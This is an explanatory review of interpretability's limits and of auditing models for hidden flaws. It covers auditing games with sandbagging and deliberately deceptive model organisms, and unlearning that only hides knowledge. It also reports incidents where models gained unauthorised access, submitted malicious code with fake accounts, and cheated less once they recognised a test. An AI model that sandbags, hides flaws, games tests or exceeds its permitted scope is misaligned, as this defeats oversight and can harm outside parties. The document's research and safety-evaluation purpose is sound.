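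A test that draws its examples from the top of the range would give this label a perfect score. Even a test over the whole range can give it too high a score. The simulation test, in its original form, scores a label by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. If the model predicts 10 for the contracts and 0 everywhere else, the correlation is 0.82, because a few large values dominate it.

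The error may be harmless if weak activations do little, and Goodfire's tests suggest that strong ones have most of the effect. But someone who relied on the label would wrongly expect the feature to be inactive in a numbered shopping list. Sampling test passages evenly across the range of activation strengths would quickly reveal the mistake.

### Many circuits that fit the same behaviour

Researchers can run a circuit to see whether it does the task, which seems to make a circuit harder to get wrong than a label, but other circuits may do the task equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to try every possibility. Their example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

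There is more than one way to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" and combine the results:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

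The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each one's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match if overwriting them with values from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Neither the network's algorithm nor its location was therefore identifiable in the statistical sense, which requires that the data allow only one value for a quantity.

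Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them down to one either.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The whole network counts as a perfect circuit, and so does any smaller part of it that still works, so some of the 85 contain others. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the problem, but nobody can count all the circuits in one to check.

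There is evidence of instability in larger networks too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts had this effect in transformers.

The choice between several working explanations matters when their predictions differ. Physicists don't have to choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities, because the two make identical predictions. The XOR circuits also give the same outputs for all four inputs, but they can predict different results if someone edits the network. Explanations of a language model that match on every prompt in a test may also differ on prompts that nobody tried.

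More varied interventions can rule out some candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is 0 or 1 and two neurons, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Switching off one neuron doesn't change the output, because the other is enough, so someone who relied on ablation might conclude that neither matters. A search for the smallest working circuit would find two, A alone and B alone, with no reason to prefer either.

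Forcing a neuron to 1 while the input is 0 separates the explanations:

| Intervention when X = 0 | Real output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "A and B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both neurons matches every row. We knew which interventions to try here because we knew the mechanism. In a large network, some alternative routes may operate only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves finding the right interventions as an open problem.

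### Passing on common inputs and failing on rare ones

*Certified Circuits* also mentions explanations that look faithful on the kind of data researchers used to find them and then fail on other data. It is easy to construct one. Imagine a model that refuses dangerous requests unless they contain a particular phrase. Neuron A is 1 for a dangerous request, neuron B is 1 when the phrase is present, and the model refuses if A − B is more than 0.5. A researcher who has noticed only neuron A explains the model as "refuses if A is 1":

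| Request | A | B | Model | Explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Dangerous | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Dangerous, with the phrase | 1 | 1 | Answers | Refuses |

Suppose one dangerous request in 100,000 contains the phrase. To test the circuit for faithfulness, the researcher keeps A and holds B at its average, which is almost zero. B is already zero on ordinary requests, so the circuit behaves just like the model. In the reverse test, the researcher holds A at its average and the model can no longer tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, so A looks like the whole mechanism.

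Testing on unseen requests probably won't help. A random sample of 10,000 dangerous requests has a 90% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case the explanation scores 100%. The researcher would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But anyone who knows the phrase can make the explanation fail every time.

Forcing B to 1 would reveal the exception, and a researcher could in principle do this to every neuron in turn. But if the exception depended on two neurons being active together, the researcher would have to test pairs of neurons, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them.

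### What the checks rule out

No single check covers all these errors, and each has its own blind spot:

| Check | Error it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with randomised networks | The method would find the same thing in a network that has learned nothing | Whether the trained model uses what it has learned |
| Predicting unseen cases | The explanation fits only the examples behind it | Inputs unlike the test cases |
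| Ablation and other interventions | The component has no effect on the behaviour | Backups, and other explanations that predict the same effects |
| Trying the method on a model with a known mechanism | The method fails even when the answer is available | Whether real models resemble the test model |

Researchers can choose what to randomise. Resetting a single layer shows whether that layer learned anything relevant, while a half-trained copy of the model helps to show when it did. Twenty random versions are enough for a result below the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21. This takes little compute for a probe but much more for a large SAE, because each random version needs its own SAE.

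The only direct way to test whether a method finds the right mechanism is to try it where the mechanism is already known. In the earlier experiment with artificial activations, researchers could tell that two common types of SAE had missed almost every feature only because they knew the right answers. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because researchers design the test models to be simple enough to understand completely.

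*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and list the alternatives they have not ruled out. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. Much of the work with natural language autoencoders and attribution graphs is exploratory, and it becomes a problem only when someone presents a hypothesis as a finding.

### The complexity gap

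Could a simple explanation of a complicated model be right about every input? Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that it could not. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. If f is the model and g is the explanation, the "complexity gap" theorem is:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

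Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Suppose g is that much simpler than f but agrees with it on every input. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. But K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest program for f, so it can't be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

This is nearly true by definition, and its implications for real models depend on its assumptions. One assumption is that an explanation is a complete substitute for the model, with an output for every possible input. The account of how Claude got from Dallas to Austin isn't an explanation in this sense, because it covers only a narrow set of prompts. Rao also argues that explanations for a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model.

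The theorem also measures simplicity by the length of a program, regardless of how long the program takes to run or whether anyone can understand it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to recreate it exactly. AlphaZero is therefore simple by Rao's measure, and "run the training again" counts as a short and perfect explanation, even though it doesn't help anyone understand why AlphaZero made a particular move.

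Nobody can calculate K(f) for a real model, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A model of a complicated subject can also be relatively simple. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) constructs a case in which a model closely approximates an extremely complex source but still has a comparatively short, completely faithful explanation.

Finally, the theorem guarantees only one error, which could be on a single prompt out of the 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The error could also be tiny, such as a difference in the last decimal place of a probability. Rao distinguishes the average error from the worst-case error, which can differ greatly. In the example of the secret phrase, the average error is small because the explanation is wrong about only one dangerous request in 100,000, but the worst-case error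 is large because the explanation is completely wrong about that request.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The complexity gap alone does not support this conclusion, because a simple explanation could still be correct on every prompt except one that nobody will ever write.

Another of Rao's results is about how long an explanation might have to be. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 when the input moves a distance of 1, and we want an error of at most 0.1. We could divide the input space into a grid and record one value for each cell. This takes 64 cells with two input dimensions and about 1.1 trillion with ten. These counts are only upper limits, because a grid ignores any pattern in the function. If the output is a weighted sum of the ten inputs plus a constant, eleven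 numbers describe it exactly.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has made a conjecture about how much pattern there is to find in a trained network. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

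The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits. These are networks of simple logical operations in which every step can be undone, and they are unrelated to the circuits that researchers find in language models. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

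With n = 3, there are 64 inputs that end in three zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a one in eight chance of giving an output that ends in three zeros, so we would expect eight such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly (7/8)^64, or one in 5,000. With n = 10, the chance is about one in 10^445. Yet some circuits never give such an output for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns all the final zeros into ones.

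Under the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and either accepts or rejects. It meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, there is a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that it accepts.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Trying every input would take far longer, because there are 2^200 of them when n = 100.

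The property has the same form as what safety researchers most want to know, which is whether any prompt will make a model do something harmful. But an accepted explanation would not prove that a circuit has the property. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists expect to be false. ARC therefore allows the program to accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property by luck. The program must accept every such circuit that has it, so it will probably accept many similar ones that don't.

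The calculation of how unlikely the property is relies on another conjecture, that a random circuit can be treated as a random shuffle of its inputs. ARC doubts that anyone could prove the no-coincidence conjecture even if it is true. The no-coincidence conjecture is also about logical circuits, so applying it to language models takes a further step. ARC reasons that a trained network's accuracy would also be an outrageous coincidence in a random network, and so must have an explanation in the trained network's structure.

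The explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC wants to give it to an algorithm, which would use it to estimate how often the model will do something harmful. The conjecture is compatible with Rao's theorem because the theorem rules out only explanations that are much simpler than the model.

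Even if a good explanation exists, people may not be able to find it. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director thinks it "very likely" that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. According to the essay, nobody can currently analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, so they have to run it and count its correct answers.

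Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a model's weights in this way, analysing the finished model would not reveal how it works. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so real models may be much easier to analyse. ARC nevertheless plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this plan and notes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

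## Do inspection tools find hidden problems in models?

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in an ordinary language model, so researchers put a known flaw in a model and see whether other people find it. In such an auditing game, one team trains a problem into the model, often along with a tendency to deny it, and investigators look for the problem without knowing what it is. The organisers can give some investigators more access than others, to compare inspection with questioning the model or reading its training data. Researchers call the altered models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

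Anthropic ran an early game in 2025 with a model it had trained to seek high scores from the reward model, the automated judge that grades answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the techniques that helped, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). But the successful teams could also search the training data for signs of the objective, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

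### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder game about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do and so looks less dangerous than it is. AISI describes the project as a test of ten detection methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise their scores by at least 10 percentage points to show that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

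A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, a score that flipping a coin for each model would beat half the time.

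Reading transcripts failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team found it hard to judge how much to trust them.

Training worked best, restoring both sandbaggers to full performance after a single correct demonstration from the test in question. Some honest models also improved, so a jump in the score didn't identify a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a way to remove sandbagging, since developers can use it without knowing whether a model is sandbagging. They also found SAEs promising in a later analysis, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

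With one blue team and so few models, the game can't provide reliable error rates for any method. The red team could also build the flaw in directly, as a malicious developer might, which may make it harder to find than a flaw that arises by accident. But a password-locked model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that has its own reasons to underperform.

### Does inspection add anything to asking questions?

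Human investigators can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. To run many more audits, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

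The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The best additional tools were other ways of prompting. In one, the model continues raw text without the chat format. In another, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what kind of conversation it was trained on. These techniques raised the success rate to 58.0% and 53.2% when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

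The effect of inspection depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed model. They had taught the behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations. They had then discouraged confessions either by showing the model good denials or by also penalising confessions. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent had one of five inspection tools:

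| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained on denials | Confessions also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Inspection tools helped with the models that were already easiest to audit, but they made audits slightly worse for the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Those models are probably closer to the ones an auditor would worry about.

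These averages include some clear successes for inspection tools. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but the best prompting tools succeeded 15 times. No inspection tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, whereas having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in almost every attempt.

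The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just output the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have investigated those features. Another tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the model often reported faults it didn't have and the agent pursued them.

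The 2026 benchmark *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, has far more models (720) but simpler planted behaviours. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third were trained to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explanation. An agent had to predict a model's decisions in new cases after seeing ten of its decisions and sometimes the output of one tool.

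This design addresses a common problem, which is that a tool can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy:

gain ≤ √(I / 2).

Here, I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision beyond what the agent can learn from the ten earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. A yes-or-no decision contains at most 0.69 nats. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can help.

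When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model for them worked at least as well as any inspection tool. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measured how sensitive the decision was to each fact improved accuracy by 3–5 points. The best of these was RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find small circuits of neurons. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tools mostly showed which facts were in the prompt, and much less clearly which ones determined the answer.

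Natural language autoencoders have done better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using them outperformed the baselines at auditing an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. This would help outside auditors, who may not have access to that data.

### Sparse autoencoders, neurons and probes as detectors

Known kinds of problems, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, are easier to recognise than unknown ones are to discover, because researchers who know what to look for can train a probe to detect it. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders were worse than such probes at detecting harmful intent.

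This is not surprising, because a probe is trained on the exact distinction that matters, while an SAE only has to reproduce activations. Probes also did much better than SAE features in the study of a chess-playing transformer.

Later evidence on SAEs is mostly negative. They gave little benefit on average in *AuditBench* and no reliable benefit in *Pando*. Szablewski and colleagues found so little valid signal from SAEs that they left them out of their main results. The model that opposed AI regulation is a counterexample, because the SAE helped expose its bias without anyone needing to suspect it beforehand.

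Individual neurons offer the same advantage without a second network to train. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them, the words they promote and automated descriptions of them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons could therefore be useful before anyone has collected examples of a new kind of misuse.

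Shone and Dunlap also looked for behaviours that finetuning had added, by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of their test models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, partly because finetuning tends to reuse functions that neurons already have. But it requires the original model and would not reveal a flaw that existed before finetuning.

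Companies have so far put probes to more practical use than any other inspection tool. Google has added them to its production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026). Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. If the residual stream has 5,000 entries, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications, compared with billions for the model itself.

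Anthropic uses probes too, and the LessWrong review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two systems. Anthropic's probes read all the layers and classify the user's message together with the model's reply, to detect misuse involving chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google's probes read one middle layer and only the user's input, and they target cyberattacks, which the review describes as more difficult. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tested. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

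Both systems detect misuse by people. Detecting misbehaviour by the model itself could be harder, especially if developers also use a probe's output to decide what to reward in training. The model might then learn to misbehave in ways that the probe doesn't detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports progress on one kind of misbehaviour, exploiting flaws in the scoring. The company found a clear internal signal of this behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be valuable.

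### Knowledge that "unlearning" leaves behind

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and they usually judge the result by a test score. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone this "unlearning" for cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives the figures.

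The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, which is what random guessing would give. But a model could pick option C every time and still contain the knowledge needed to answer correctly. The researchers therefore removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

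This first piece of evidence came from the probabilities in the model's output, so it didn't require inspection. Inspection showed how the methods worked. The ones that looked most successful on the ordinary test had in effect installed a backdoor that scrambled the model's calculations whenever it read text about cybersecurity. Others suppressed the answer just before the output, after earlier layers had apparently worked it out. They did this by strengthening certain neurons that are active on all text, by 3 to 50 times and in one case by hundreds of times.

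The researchers could also reverse some of the damage. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the model's activations raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction can't teach a model anything about cybersecurity, so the information must already have been in the model.

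Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it, so these results don't show that the 14 models could help a hacker as much as before. The other nine may also still have the knowledge, since hiding it more thoroughly would give the same result. An earlier experiment, by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in 2024, suggests how easily someone might recover it. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other such facts, which could not be inferred from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

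The developers of these models wanted to remove the knowledge and hid it as a side effect, whereas models in an auditing game are given a hidden problem on purpose. The developers' models are therefore some of the best evidence that inspection can expose a problem nobody planted, although the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Most model organisms get their flaw from brief training on one narrow subject, which can make the flaw unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training and found a recognisable difference even on the first few tokens of random text. When the researchers added this difference to a model's activations, the model produced text similar to its finetuning data.

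Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether inspection tools can detect a quirk. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the quirk appeared about equally often, but the inspection tools still gave very different results. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the model's original post-training, which often made it harder to detect. Quirks were generally even harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

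Unrealistic training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from that collection and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a less damaging method. The lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability, so its poor result in *Pando* may partly be due to damage to the models.

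A more direct approach is to study behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for surprising responses and then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min). Its answer for randomNum(10, 2) was 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names evidently caused the error, which occurred in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

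Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a test question about whether the edit would change the behaviour. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, answered either from the conversation alone or with help from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when other companies' models made the predictions, and again after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

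Their explanation is that a planted quirk tends to show up as something out of place. For instance, a model's secret word may be active in an unrelated conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". Both the cause and the behaviour nearly always appeared in the tools' output, but the output seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

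Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested why a model behaved as it did, including the sum where Claude ignored a rigged calculator. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tool produces ideas nobody would otherwise have, though it may still help someone with several plausible guesses find out which is right.

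The experiment was limited to behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt, which anyone with access to the model could do without inspecting it. It also excluded activation patching and other interventions, because they would come too close to running the experiment itself. Inspection might be more useful for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so.

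*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Nobody planted these problems, so the investigators have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

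## How does limited inspection affect confidence in deployed models?

Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will always behave as intended, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They have to judge from incomplete evidence whether it is safe enough to release. They test its behaviour, read its chain of thought, monitor it in use and, to a lesser extent, inspect its activations.

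Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines such evidence in an argument with eight main claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed flaw that affects them everywhere. Four lines of evidence support this claim: the record of earlier Claude models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if Claude models routinely behaved better in tests than in real work, both the record of earlier models and the assessment of the new one would look too good.

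### What a clean set of tests can show

Even perfect test results leave room for rare failures. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

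| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The sample size in the second row is realistic. The automated behavioural audit of Claude Opus 5.5 had roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). If a kind of misbehaviour never appeared in those scenarios, the audit alone still could not rule out a true rate of one in 700.

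The trials also have to be independent. If the 2,000 scenarios were variations on 100 basic situations, and the model reacted the same way to every variation of a given situation, the audit would amount to 100 trials and the bound would be 3%.

A more serious problem is that the formula applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Let u be the share of real use that the tests don't cover at all. The model could fail on every one of those tasks, so the overall bound is

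(1 − u) × 3/n + u.

With 2,000 clean trials and u = 1%, this comes to about 1.15%. Three million trials would lower it only to about 1%, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about untested tasks.

Unusual circumstances of this kind have led to real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. A random sample of 2,000 of those transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of the four.

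Such behaviour can be far more common in some circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with internet access in July 2026, the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. A failure rate is therefore of little use without a description of the tasks used to measure it.

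### When the model suspects a test

If a model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, its results may not represent its behaviour in deployment, even when the tasks look exactly like real ones. In 96% of cases in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

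The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not how often it behaved differently. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it may still act as it normally would. The figure also lacks a comparison with real work. If the model considered the possibility just as often with genuine customers, that would not make tests any less like real use.

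Still, we can calculate the worst case, in which the model never misbehaves when it has considered that it might be in a test, and never considers this in real use. Only 4% of the trials would then be evidence about real use. An audit with 2,000 clean trials would provide only as much evidence as 80, and the upper bound would rise from 0.15% to 3.75%.

A direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The test was a honeypot, a task that gives the model an easy opportunity to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

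| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Telling the older model about the benchmark barely reduced its cheating, but the newer one cheated about a fifth as often when told. On this task, anyone who judged Fable 5.2 by a test it recognised would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, comes from a couple of days' work on one task, where the clue that it was a test was far more obvious than in most tests.

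Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on peralice's control, an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Some of its improvement on honeypots may therefore come from recognising them.

The same uncertainty limits what can be learned from the July incident. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose real maintainer was not part of the exercise, then created fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Newer models did much less of this in later tests, but the behavioural results fit two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may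 have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model may also mistake real people for simulated ones. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight.

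### What a clean inspection is worth

Inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal problems that tests miss, because a model that changes its behaviour in a test may not change those workings to match. The confidence that a clean inspection justifies depends mainly on how many problems the tool would have caught.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden problem, so the chance before inspection is 10%. The tool gives a false alarm on 5% of the 900 sound models, which leaves 855 that pass. The rest depends on its detection rate:

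| Problems the tool catches | Flawed models that pass | Chance of a problem after a clean result | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 80/935, or 8.6% | 20/65, or 31% |
| 60% | 40 | 40/895, or 4.5% | 60/105, or 57% |
| 91% | 9 | 9/864, or 1.0% | 91/136, or 67% |

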